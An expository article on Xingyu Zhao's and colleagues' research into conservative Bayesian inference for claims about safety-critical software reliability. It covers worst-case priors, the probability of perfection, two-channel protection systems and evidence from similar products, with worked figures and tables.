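# Xingyu Zhao's work on conservative Bayesian inference for reliability claims

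## Reliability claims and the worst-case prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for judging how reliable a safety-critical system is, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The assessor states only those prior beliefs about the system that the evidence can justify, often just one or two. CBI then calculates the least favourable result that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs could give.

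Xingyu Zhao, who has extended the method in several directions, took his doctorate at City, University of London. He then worked at Heriot-Watt University and, according to the University of Liverpool's page *Dr Xingyu Zhao*, as a lecturer at Liverpool. He has been a full professor in Safe AI at Wuhan University since 2026, according to Wuhan University's page *Xingyu Zhao*, and is an honorary associate professor at Warwick.

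### Why testing alone runs out

A protection system acts only when the plant calls on it. Each call is a demand, and engineers measure the system's reliability by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a demand chosen at random from its real use. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, so the randomness comes from which inputs arrive and when. Butler and Finelli explained this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993): the system's surroundings supply the inputs, and nobody can predict when one that causes a failure will arrive. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) treats the pfd as a fixed but unknown property of the system. If the system faced an unlimited series of realistic demands, the proportion of failures would settle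 at the pfd.

Operational testing is the finite version of that experiment. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, define it as testing with cases that have the same statistical properties as those in real use. The arithmetic is simplest when the tester notices every failure and the tests are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all have the same chance of failure and do not influence one another. A system with a pfd of p then passes all n tests with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The classical rule is to test until a system with that pfd would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. For p = 10⁻³, this takes 2,995 tests without a failure.

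The number of tests needed grows in inverse proportion to p. A bound of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 tests. A bound of 10⁻⁹, which Zhao cites as the claim for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of the UK European Pressurised Reactor, takes about three billion. The same problem arises for systems that run continuously. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so the expected wait for the first failure when testing one copy is about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel reduces the wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

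### The trouble with priors

Besides test results, an assessor may know how carefully the developers worked, what analysis of the code found, and how similar products have behaved. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the tests. Before testing, the assessor expresses uncertainty about the pfd as a probability distribution, the prior. If the system passes all n tests, Bayes' theorem reweights each possible value x of the pfd by (1−x)ⁿ, the probability that a system with that pfd would pass them all. The result is the posterior. Confidence in a bound is then the posterior probability that the pfd lies below it, whereas 95% confidence in classical testing means that a system with a pfd above the bound would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time.

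Changing the method does not remove the shortage of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an assessor who initially knows almost nothing about a continuously running system. After any failure-free period, this assessor should give even odds that the system will run for the same length of time again without failing. Claiming a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours therefore requires 10⁹ failure-free hours. Someone who wants to claim a median of 10⁶ hours but can test for only 10³ must, in effect, believe the 10⁶ figure before testing begins, so at such levels nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior.

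The prior therefore needs to be justified, but a complete prior is very hard to justify. It assigns a probability to every range of values between 0 and 1, and experts struggle to justify even one or two such numbers. Assessors usually pick a standard curve that makes the algebra easy. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of autonomous vehicles, object that the curve then contains assumptions that nobody has argued for. The choice of curve may do no harm when the data contain many failures, but it can determine the result when there are few or none. Two common choices are the uniform prior, which treats all values alike, and the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. For 95% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³, the uniform prior requires 2,994 failure-free tests and the Jeffreys prior about 1,920,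 a reduction of about a third with no additional evidence about the system.

### The founding result of 2011

CBI began as an attempt to formalise an informal argument. In the early 1990s, during the licensing of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, experts could not agree that the evidence supported a pfd of 10⁻⁴ for the software in its primary protection system. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), the discussion then went roughly like this: we are reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, so let us claim only 10⁻³ and treat that as the true figure. In that paper, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and David Wright worked out when such reasoning is sound. Zhao did not contribute to it, though Littlewood and Bloomfield later supervised his doctorate.

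Suppose an expert has confidence θ that the pfd is no greater than ε, and will say nothing more. (In Zhao's later work ε is the engineering goal, the failure probability that the developers aimed for.) The expert's doubt is 1−θ. Bishop and colleagues looked for an upper limit on the expected pfd, the average value of the pfd over the expert's beliefs, which is also the expert's probability that the next demand will fail. The average is highest if the whole of θ sits at ε and the whole of the doubt sits at 1, the pfd of a system that always fails. It then equals

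θε + (1−θ).

The doubt term dominates this sum. An expert who wants to claim an expected pfd of 10⁻³ needs 99.91% confidence that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues accept that such a severe result has little practical use.

Successful tests quickly lower the worst-case expected pfd. A single success rules out a system that always fails, so the worst-case prior can no longer place the doubt at 1. After n successes it still has two points, with θ at ε and the doubt at an intermediate value that depends on n. This value is high enough to raise the expected pfd but low enough for the system to have had a fair chance of passing the tests. An expert with 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.0005 can claim an expected pfd of only about 0.0105 before testing. Fifty failure-free demands reduce that to 0.000573. Further testing brings the figure closer to 0.0005, but never below it.

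### The lowest confidence after failure-free tests

Safety decisions often depend on confidence in a bound rather than on an average. Zhao and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of confidence in a 2019 conference paper, which they extended into the 2020 study of vehicles. They state the theorem for miles driven, and it covers tests with some failures as well as tests with none. The failure-free case also applies to demands on a protection system, and its derivation is short enough to give here.

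The assessor states that P(pfd ≤ ε) = θ and wants to know how much confidence n failure-free tests give in a claimed bound p that is larger than ε. For any prior that fits this statement, A is the sum, over all values x up to p, of the prior probability of x times (1−x)ⁿ, and B is the same sum over all values above p. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior confidence in the bound is A/(A+B). The worst-case prior makes A as small, and B as large, as the assessor's statement allows.

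The mass θ has to lie somewhere between 0 and ε. Since (1−x)ⁿ falls as x rises, this mass adds least to A when all of it sits at ε. The other 1−θ lies above ε, and any part of it between ε and p would count in favour of the claim, so the worst-case prior leaves that stretch empty. Above p, the factor (1−x)ⁿ is largest at the lowest available value, just past p. In engineering terms, the bad system most likely to slip through the tests is one that only narrowly misses the bound. This gives A = (1−ε)ⁿθ, while B comes as close as one likes to (1−p)ⁿ(1−θ), and the lowest posterior confidence is

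(1−ε)ⁿθ / [(1−ε)ⁿθ + (1−p)ⁿ(1−θ)].

With ε = 10⁻⁴, p = 10⁻³ and a required confidence of 95%, the formula gives about 830 failure-free tests if θ = 0.9 and about 5,710 if θ = 0.1, compared with 2,995 from the classical calculation. The conservative method can require less testing than the classical one because it takes into account what the assessor knew beforehand. The two methods require the same number of tests when θ is about 0.56.

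The result therefore depends heavily on θ. CBI guards against unsupported assumptions about the shape of the prior, but not against an inflated θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems that, after similar verification, proved as good as intended, and then adjusting it with some caution about the data. An assessor who cannot defend 0.9 in this way is not justified in using the figure of 830.

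The claimed bound also has to keep its distance from the engineering goal. With ε fixed at 10⁻⁴, the formula gives these approximate numbers of failure-free tests for 95% confidence:

| Claimed bound p | CBI, θ = 0.9 | CBI, θ = 0.1 | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 830 | 5,710 | 2,995 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,470 | 51,400 | 15,000 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 74,700 | 514,000 | 27,200 |

As p approaches ε, the good system at ε and the bad one just above p become so similar that tests can hardly distinguish them. At p = ε they coincide, and no number of tests raises the confidence above θ. When p is below ε, the confidence is zero, because the statement P(pfd ≤ ε) = θ allows a prior that puts all of θ at ε and nothing lower. That prior gives any pfd below ε a probability of zero, which Bayes' theorem cannot raise however long the system runs without failing.

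Many engineers would find this hard to accept after a million flawless demands. Bishop and colleagues also found their own version of the limit hard to accept, because they thought a real expert would eventually come to believe in any bound, however small. One remedy is for the expert to state a second, smaller value and some confidence in it, which lowers the floor to that value. But this requires estimating the extreme tail of a distribution, which experts do badly. The other remedy is to state some probability that the system never fails, and much of Zhao's early work takes this approach.

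### No prior is worst for every question

In both results the worst-case prior has two points, with probability θ at ε. When the measure is confidence in a bound, the remaining probability sits just above p, however many tests have been run. For the expected pfd, it sits at a value that changes as tests accumulate. Bishop and colleagues had already warned that a prior that is conservative for one measure is not, in general, conservative for another. Zhao and colleagues calculated how large the error can be when each prior is used for the other measure, and found that the results were too optimistic in both cases.

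In the running example, with θ = 0.9 and 830 failure-free tests, the prior that gives the highest expected pfd places the doubt at about 1.35 × 10⁻³. Failure-free tests count more heavily against that value than against one just above 10⁻³, so this prior gives 96.2% confidence in the bound, although the true minimum is 95%. After 1,200 tests, the doubt has moved to about 9.7 × 10⁻⁴, inside the bound. An assessor who used this prior would then report complete certainty that the pfd is below 10⁻³, although the true minimum is 96.4%.

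Such errors can only make the result too optimistic. The borrowed prior fits the assessor's stated beliefs, so it is one of the priors CBI searches over, and its answer cannot be lower than the lowest in that set. Anyone who assumes that a pessimistic-looking prior is pessimistic for every question is therefore likely to be overconfident, so each new question needs its own theorem to identify the worst-case prior.

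### Are worst-case priors too artificial?

Nobody believes that a system's pfd must be either exactly 10⁻⁴ or just above 10⁻³, so a regulator might ask why a posterior based on such a prior matters. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) addresses this question. Zhao did not write this paper, but Kizito Salako is a regular co-author of his. Salako and Muhammad call the worst-case priors "degenerate" and agree that they are not the assessor's beliefs as such. The assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints, and the two-point prior only identifies the lowest answer those constraints allow. If that answer seems unreasonably low, the assessor has not yet stated enough to rule it out.

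They also distinguish CBI from robust Bayesian analysis, an older field with much the same mathematics. A robust analysis finds the highest and lowest posterior values over a set of priors, and a narrow gap between them means that the choice of prior hardly matters. In CBI, the assessor considers only the worst value and asks whether it is good enough to accept the system.

Their most useful reply is that CBI becomes less pessimistic as the assessor specifies their beliefs in more detail. Suppose an assessor's beliefs follow a smooth curve, but the assessor reports only the probabilities of a few intervals under that curve. Within each interval, the worst-case prior can put the probability wherever it makes the result most pessimistic. As the intervals become narrower and more numerous, the prior has less freedom to do this, and the CBI result converges to the one that ordinary Bayesian inference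 gives with the full curve. On this view, CBI's extra pessimism comes from what the assessor has left unspecified.

Using the worst-case prior can greatly increase the testing required. Salako and Muhammad consider the probability that software will survive a given number of future demands. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. When they keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, with cuts at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the requirement rises to 46,861. The uniform prior had therefore reduced the required testing by nine-tenths through its shape inside those intervals, for which nobody had offered any evidence. The example is harsh because a uniform prior puts 99.99% of its probability above 10⁻⁴, and an assessor with real evidence of quality would start from a much more favourable prior. Moving the upper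 cut to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowers the requirement to 39,294, but moving it further to 10⁻⁵ raises it to 40,440. Shifting a cut replaces one belief with another, so it can raise or lower the requirement. Adding a cut while keeping the old ones can never make the worst case worse, because it only removes priors from the set.

The convergence answers the logical objection better than the practical one. It holds in the limit of very many intervals, but assessors use CBI because experts can defend only one or two. Zhao's thesis describes a more modest way to narrow the set of priors, called pruning, which comes from an idea of Littlewood's. The assessor examines the priors that fit the stated beliefs, discards whole classes of them as unbelievable, such as those with the wrong general shape, and takes the worst of the rest. The assessor has to prune before seeing the test results, because discarding priors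 in response to a disappointing posterior would be changing the beliefs to suit the answer.

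## The probability that a program never fails

In much of Zhao's early work, the assessor gets below the floor set by the engineering goal ε by assigning some probability to perfection, a pfd of exactly zero. A perfect program never fails in a way that threatens safety in its intended use, however long it runs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, chose "perfection" over "correctness" because engineers usually judge correctness against a long list of detailed requirements.

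### Why claim perfection?

In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) suggest that a claim of perfection can be easier to believe than a claim that the pfd is 10⁻⁹, even though it sounds bolder. Someone who claims perfection can point to a design so simple that its developers had a real chance of getting it right, whereas someone who claims 10⁻⁹ seems to concede that the program has faults and must still persuade others to accept an extraordinarily small number. A claim of perfection also suits the evidence that developers collect, because proofs and inspections are meant to find faults and reveal little about how often a missed fault would cause a failure.

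A probability of perfection is also useful because operators of a protection system usually care whether it will work every time in its life. For a 99% chance of surviving 100 demands, the system's probability of failure on demand must be about 10⁻⁴, and for 10,000 demands it must be about 10⁻⁶. A 99% probability of perfection gives at least that chance for any number of demands.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that the probability of operating without failure for any period is at least the probability of perfection. They add that, unlike a pfd, a probability of perfection still holds in a new setting where the same demands arrive with different frequencies. But they would not rely on it alone, because the assessor also needs evidence that the software would seldom fail even if it did contain faults. Suppose there is a 90%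 probability that an aircraft's software has no catastrophic fault, and a faulty version would fail on 1% of flights. Few people would accept the 10% probability that the software is faulty.

### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Perfection also has a use in 1-out-of-2 systems, which fail on a demand only if both channels fail. If each channel has a pfd of 10⁻³, it is unsafe to multiply the two and claim 10⁻⁶ for the system, as experiments with separately developed programs have shown. Some demands are harder than others, so a demand on which one program fails is more likely than average to make the other fail.

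Littlewood met the problem at Sizewell B, where the primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a believable claim of perfection. The secondary system was far simpler and did not depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby generalised this arrangement. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults, so the assessor estimates its pfd. Channel B is simple and may be perfect, so the assessor estimates its probability of non-perfection (pnp). They treat the pnp as a fact about the world, namely the proportion of imperfect programs among all those that the same development process might have produced for this task.

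The system can fail on a demand only if A fails on it and B is imperfect. An imperfect B might still handle many of the demands that defeat A, but Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that it handles none of them. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect. Once the two probabilities are known, these events are independent. B's imperfection is a property of the whole program and gives no hint about whether this particular demand is one that A gets wrong. Therefore

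system pfd ≤ (pfd of A) × (pnp of B).

The same step would not work for two pfds, because B failing on a particular demand is evidence that the demand is hard.

In practice the assessor is unsure of both numbers, and doubt about one may increase doubt about the other. If A fails in testing, for instance, this may be a sign that the developers misunderstood requirements that B shares. Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability to such common causes and assume that the system is certain to fail if one is present. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible figure, in which case the claimed probability of system failure can't be lower than 10⁻⁵.

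Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, found a way to avoid judging the dependence. The assessor states a bound for each channel and a doubt about each bound, then multiplies the bounds and adds the doubts. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that B's pnp is below 10⁻². The system's pfd can exceed 10⁻⁷ only if at least one of these beliefs is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, however the doubts are related, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd does not exceed 10⁻⁷.

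The same beliefs support almost nothing if the assessor wants the expected pfd instead. In the worst case both beliefs are wrong together, A always fails and B is imperfect, and this has a probability of 5%. The limit on the expected pfd is then about 0.05. To bring it down, the assessor has to rule out very bad values altogether. If A's pfd is certainly below 10⁻³ and B's pnp certainly below 0.1, Littlewood and Povyakalo's theorem lowers the limit to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. (They print 10⁻⁵, because of a slip in one term.)

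### How much testing adds

All of this requires a probability that B is perfect, and the 2015 paper examines how far failure-free tests can help to supply it. The assessor states that the pfd is exactly zero with probability θ and at least y with probability x. The remaining probability, 1−x−θ, is that the program is imperfect but has a pfd below y.

After n failure-free tests, the posterior probability of perfection is θ divided by the total probability of passing them all. A perfect program passes with certainty, so it contributes θ to that total. The worst-case prior makes the rest of the total as large as the assessor's statements allow. It puts the 1−x−θ just above zero, where a program passes almost any number of tests, and it puts the x at y, the lowest value open to it. The total is then θ + (1−x−θ) + x(1−y)ⁿ, and the lowest posterior probability of perfection is

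θ / [1 − x + x(1−y)ⁿ].

As n grows, the last term vanishes and the result approaches a ceiling of θ/(1−x). With θ = 0.9, x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, a thousand tests raise the confidence from 0.9 to 0.929, and ten thousand raise it to 0.947, where it remains after a hundred thousand. Testing can rule out a pfd of 0.001 or more, but it cannot distinguish a perfect program from one with a tiny pfd.

Oddly, an assessor who thinks better of the program, and gives only 1% instead of 5% to a pfd of 0.001 or more, gets a lower ceiling, 0.909. The other 4% has moved to small pfds, which tests cannot rule out. The ceiling disappears only if the assessor gives no probability to values between zero and y. With θ = 0.9 and x = 0.1, ten thousand tests then give a probability of 0.999995 that the program never fails, but Zhao and colleagues do not think anyone could reasonably exclude those values beforehand.

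### Ruling out unreasonable priors

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the set of priors before testing begins. An assessor might give a 50% chance to a pfd of exactly zero, but hardly anyone would give a 20% chance to a pfd of exactly 0.1234. They therefore allow a lump of probability only at zero, and require every other value to have some probability density, since no value is impossible. They allow exceptions, such as when the software may mishandle a known type of event that occurs at a known rate.

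These two conditions do not raise the ceiling by themselves, because a smooth curve can crowd its probability as close to zero as one likes. Zhao and colleagues go on to assume that the non-zero part of the prior is a Beta distribution, one of a standard family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable shape parameters. The worst Beta curves turned out to be U-shaped, with infinite density at both ends. Zhao and colleagues judged these unreasonable as well and kept only curves with a single peak. For θ = 0.9, x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, the lowest posterior probabilities of perfection are:

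| Failure-free tests | Any prior | Any Beta curve | Single-peaked Beta curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.929 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| 10,000 | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.993 |
| 100,000 | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.999 |

A single-peaked Beta curve removes the ceiling, so enough testing brings the assessor as near to certainty as desired. The extra confidence depends on an assumption the assessor never stated, that tiny non-zero pfds are very unlikely. The assessor gave 5% to non-zero pfds below 10⁻³. The curve that Zhao and colleagues believe to be the worst of this kind, which is highest at zero and falls steadily from there, gives less than 0.07% to non-zero pfds below 10⁻⁵. Without the curve, an assessor who starts from 0.9 would have to defend a total probability of at most about 0.6% for the non-zero pfds too small for the tests to reveal in order to reach 0.993.

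Zhao and colleagues offer the Beta family only as an illustration, accept that a regulator might reasonably reject it, and do not claim that their values of θ, x and y are realistic. They found the worst curves by numerical search and could not prove which one is worst. They also did not know whether a single peak would be enough without the Beta assumption, though they thought similar restrictions might work for other families of curves.

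A single peak is not enough. Suppose θ is 0.9 again, with almost all of the 5% spread evenly over a very narrow strip next to zero, and the rest of the probability that the program is imperfect spread evenly, and much more thinly, from there up to 1. This prior has one peak and no gaps, and rounding off its corners would barely change the result. After ten thousand failure-free tests, it still gives a probability of only 0.947 that the program never fails. The rise to 0.993 therefore comes from the particular shape of the Beta curves. CBI was meant to avoid this kind of assumption, and Zhao himself objected to it in the 2020 study of vehicles. Pruning could still be sound if the assessor had a reason to think tiny non-zero pfds unlikely, but it would be clearer to state that belief directly as another constraint.

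### Predicting failure-free operation instead

The ceiling may matter less for a single system than it seems, because most operators only need to know whether a program will handle a finite number of future demands without failing, not whether it is perfect. A program with a very small pfd almost certainly will. Strigini and Povyakalo had already applied worst-case reasoning to this question, using only the prior probability of perfection.

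As with the expected pfd, the worst-case prior puts all the probability that the program can fail at a single intermediate pfd. That value depends on how many demands the program has already passed and how many it still faces. For a prior probability of 0.9 that the program never fails, a thousand failure-free tests and a hundred future demands, Strigini and Povyakalo put the chance of survival above 95%, though their formula gives about 99.6%.

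If that 0.9 were the only prior belief, the same thousand tests would not raise the worst-case probability of perfection. They would still greatly improve the forecast, because any faults they missed would also be unlikely to cause a failure in the next hundred demands. The advantage fades as the forecast covers more demands, and over an unlimited future the guaranteed chance of survival falls back to 0.9. A single failure would reduce the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, since engineers normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails and look for the fault.

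### Quasi-perfection

A forecast for one channel does not give the pnp that the two-channel argument needs. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) therefore changed the claim about channel B from perfection to quasi-perfection. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is no greater than a threshold ε, small enough that the channel would in practice behave like a perfect one. For a reactor protection channel that might face two demands a year for fifty years, a 99% chance of no failure would require an ε of about 10⁻⁴. The idea develops a suggestion by Strigini and Povyakalo, who had noted that even a long, flawless record cannot prove that a past product was free of faults.

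Let a be the pfd of channel A and q the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. If B is not quasi-perfect, the argument is the same as Littlewood and Rushby's and contributes at most aq. If B is quasi-perfect, both channels can still fail together, but no more often than B fails alone, which contributes at most ε(1−q). The bound is

system pfd ≤ ε(1−q) + aq.

Setting ε to zero recovers the original product. In the example with bounds of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², each held with 95% confidence, setting ε to 10⁻⁷ gives a system claim of 1.99 × 10⁻⁷ with 90% confidence, about twice the figure for perfection. The bound is a weighted average of ε and a, so it cannot fall below ε when A is the less reliable channel. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ might therefore be enough for a single channel, but it could not support a claim of 10⁻⁷ for a pair.

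In return, testing becomes more informative. The probability that was previously placed just above zero, where no test could detect it, now supports the claim if it lies below ε. In the worst case it lies just above ε, where well over 1/ε tests will expose it. Zhao and colleagues illustrated this with numbers loosely based on an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 6 of 27 versions of a program never failed in extensive testing. The assessor is 95% confident in each of three statements: that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, that at least 22% of programs like B are perfect, and that at least 7% have a pfd above about 0.0014. The 5% doubts about these statements add up to 15%, so the result has 85% confidence. Zhao and colleagues also tried a more favourable case in which at least 90% of such programs are perfect.

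The table gives the resulting bounds on the system's pfd for ε = 10⁻⁶. The row for 10⁶ tests follows from the same formulas. The last column applies the classical 95% rule to B's tests alone, since the system cannot fail more often than B.

| Failure-free tests of B | Perfection, 22% | Quasi-perfection, 22% | Perfection, 90% | Quasi-perfection, 90% | B's tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
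| 10⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

At ten million tests, quasi-perfection improves on pure perfection by a factor of about 75 in the less favourable case. But with that many tests the classical calculation, which needs no prior beliefs and ignores channel A, does better still. In these examples quasi-perfection is the best of the three methods only with the strong prior and around a million tests. With the same prior and fewer tests, pure perfection gives a better bound than quasi-perfection. Zhao and colleagues recommend calculating both bounds and using the better one, since both are conservative.

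A reviewer of the 2017 paper raised the more basic doubt that assessors who won't specify a full distribution, because they may have to defend it in court, may be just as unwilling to specify a few points on it. Zhao and colleagues replied that a few points are much easier to justify, and that an assessor who cannot supply even those should not make the claim. The result depends mostly on the figures for perfection, and a later paper, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, looks for support for them in the record of earlier, similar systems.

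### Watching the channels separately

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, objects to treating a two-channel system as a black box, where the assessor records only whether the system as a whole worked. In his white-box model, the assessor records what each channel did. He keeps Littlewood and Rushby's assumptions, including the pessimistic one that channel B, if imperfect, fails whenever channel A does.

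Suppose that B fails once while A works. B is now known to be imperfect, but a black-box assessor counts the demand as a success and becomes more confident in the system. The white-box model correctly reduces B's probability of perfection to zero. If instead A fails once while B works, nobody should be surprised, since A is expected to fail occasionally. But under the pessimistic assumption an imperfect B would have failed too, so the white-box model raises the probability that B is perfect to one, and with it the probability that the system is perfect. Popov rightly calls this implausible. The assumption is safe for bounding the probability of failure on one demand, but it becomes far too optimistic when an assessor treats it as a fact when learning from data.

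Even without any failures, the black-box model can give more favourable predictions than the white-box model, as it did in Popov's invented example of 5,000 flawless demands. This is because A's own success already explains why the system never failed, so the flawless record is weaker evidence about B.

This criticism does not apply to the Littlewood–Rushby bound, because the bound concerns a single demand and takes the two probabilities as given. Part of it also does not apply to the 2017 method, which updates the beliefs about B on tests of B itself, where any failure would be noticed. However, Popov's result rules out building the pessimistic assumption into a joint prior for both channels and then updating that prior on a record in which A has failed.

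## Evidence from similar systems and earlier versions

Developers of safety-critical software often argue for a new system by pointing out that similar systems they built in the same way did not fail. In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* (2018), Zhao, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini and Wright turned this informal argument into a calculation. They wanted a defensible figure for the probability of perfection, which the two-channel argument needs for its simpler channel.

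### From a development process to a test record

Their model has three levels. The top level is the development process, which produces a perfect program with an unknown probability θPP, equal to one minus the pnp of the two-channel argument. The middle level is the K products that the developers built. Each has its own pfd, which the model treats as an independent draw from a distribution that depends on the process. The bottom level is the tests, with n demands for each product.

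An ordinary Bayesian analysis would need the full shape of that distribution, including how the pfds of imperfect products are spread. Zhao and colleagues showed that one further number is enough. R is the probability that a product of this process is imperfect but still passes all n tests. A product can earn a clean record in only two ways: by being perfect, with probability θPP, or by being imperfect and passing anyway, with probability R. The chance of a clean record is therefore θPP + R, and since the products are independent draws, the chance that all K have clean records is

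(θPP + R)ᴷ.

Failure-free records are therefore evidence that the sum is close to one. They cannot show how much of it comes from perfect products and how much from reliable but imperfect ones, so the assessor has to decide that from prior beliefs.

The number of products usually matters more than the length of each record. In a simplified version of the model, every imperfect product has a pfd of 0.001, and the assessor starts with a 0.05 doubt that θPP is at least 0.9 and a 0.1 doubt that it is at least 0.99. Ten products with 10,000 clean tests each reduce the first doubt to 0.021. Running a hundred times as many tests on each product makes almost no difference, because 10,000 tests already expose nearly every imperfect product. Fifty products with 10,000 clean tests each reduce the first doubt to 0.0005.

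### When clean records increase the doubt

In the full model, the pfds of imperfect products can take any values. Suppose the assessor states one percentile for each unknown, with 95% confidence that θPP is at least 0.9 and 95% confidence that R is at least 0.09. If ten products then pass all their tests, the worst-case probability that θPP is below 0.9 rises from 0.05 to 0.057.

The cause is a rival process that the stated beliefs do not rule out. Just under 90% of its products are perfect, and all the others are reliable enough to pass the tests. This process is certain to produce ten clean records, and the worst-case prior assigns it the entire 0.05 probability of doubt. Most of the remaining probability goes to a process that makes 90% perfect products, 9% imperfect ones that pass and 1% that fail. That process produces ten clean records with a probability of only 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.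 The records therefore favour the rival, whose products are all reliable but slightly too few of them perfect. More clean records increase the doubt further, and with 500 it would be about 0.89.

To fix this, the assessor has to specify more beliefs. Zhao and colleagues propose two percentiles for θPP, one percentile for R and an upper limit on R. In their best case, the assessor again has a doubt of 0.05 that θPP reaches 0.9, and a doubt of 0.1 that it reaches 0.99. The assessor is also 95% confident that R is at least 0.009 and certain that it is below 0.0095. At most about 91% of the rival's products can now pass, so it would be very unlikely to produce 50 clean records. Seeing 50 clean records therefore cuts the doubt from 0.05 to about 0.0005, whereas seeing ten cuts it only to 0.021.

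This gain depends on the upper limit. If the assessor can only say that R is below 0.06, the same 50 records leave a doubt of 0.008. With a limit of 0.098 the doubt is 0.051, slightly more than at the start. All these figures are maximums for the doubt. (One sentence in the paper implies a minimum, but the proof establishes a maximum.)

The limit of 0.0095 also implies a much stronger belief than it seems to. The assessor allows a 5% chance that more than a tenth of the products are imperfect. In that case, an R below 0.0095 means that the tests would expose more than nine in ten of the imperfect products. This is the same difficulty that arose earlier with tiny non-zero pfds.

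### Negotiating the numbers

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a regulator and a licensee, the company that wants to operate the plant, could use the model to organise their negotiation. The licensee would present the seven numbers behind its overall confidence instead of asking the regulator to trust that confidence.

In their example, a licensee and a regulator first agree on the claim that θPP is at least 0.9. The licensee's doubt about it is 0.05 and the regulator's is 0.1. They then fix the other reference values, 0.99 for θPP and 0.009 for R, and each states a belief about them. Finally, the licensee puts the upper limit on R at 0.0095 and the regulator puts it at 0.0098. After 50 clean records, the licensee's doubt is 0.0005 and the regulator's is 0.0012, so their disagreement hardly matters.

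If the regulator accepted only a limit of 0.098, the regulator's doubt would be 0.11, higher than before anyone looked at the records. A regulator who kept the limit of 0.0098 but started with a doubt of 0.5 about the main claim would end with a doubt of 0.011. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect the parties to argue mainly about that initial doubt and the limit on R. They chose the numbers only for illustration, and real parties would rarely agree so closely about R.

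### What counts as a similar system?

The model requires the earlier products and the new one to be independent draws from the same population. This is most plausible for a product line that one company developed with the same team, tools and procedures throughout, and with similar budgets and deadlines. A broader class, such as all software written to a particular standard, supplies more products but weakens the argument. Some companies may be consistently better than others or may report failures poorly, and the assessor may have unintentionally picked the more successful products.

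Few real product lines have close to 50 products. An assessor could get a larger K by counting installations of a single product in many plants and treating each plant as a draw from a population of environments. This gives the probability that the product is perfect in a randomly chosen plant, but the two-channel argument requires the probability for the particular plant where the other channel has its stated pfd. The assessor therefore cannot use the figure directly.

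The formula also assumes the same n for every product. If the records differ in length, the assessor can set n to the length of the shortest record, or leave that product out and reduce K by one. R is hard to judge because it combines how often the process leaves faults with how rarely those faults cause failures. R also depends on n, so a belief about R for 1,000 tests does not apply to 10,000.

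An anonymous reviewer worried that the results would be hard to apply, but did not expect one paper to solve that problem. The reviewer compared the method to Hoare logic, a system for proving programs correct, which some developers still called infeasible after fifty years while others used it routinely. The reviewer suggested that perhaps only the regulator would need to understand the method, and could require assessors to supply the numbers. Zhao and colleagues thought this a fair assessment, and replied that the parties could probably settle three of the seven numbers early and negotiate only the other four.

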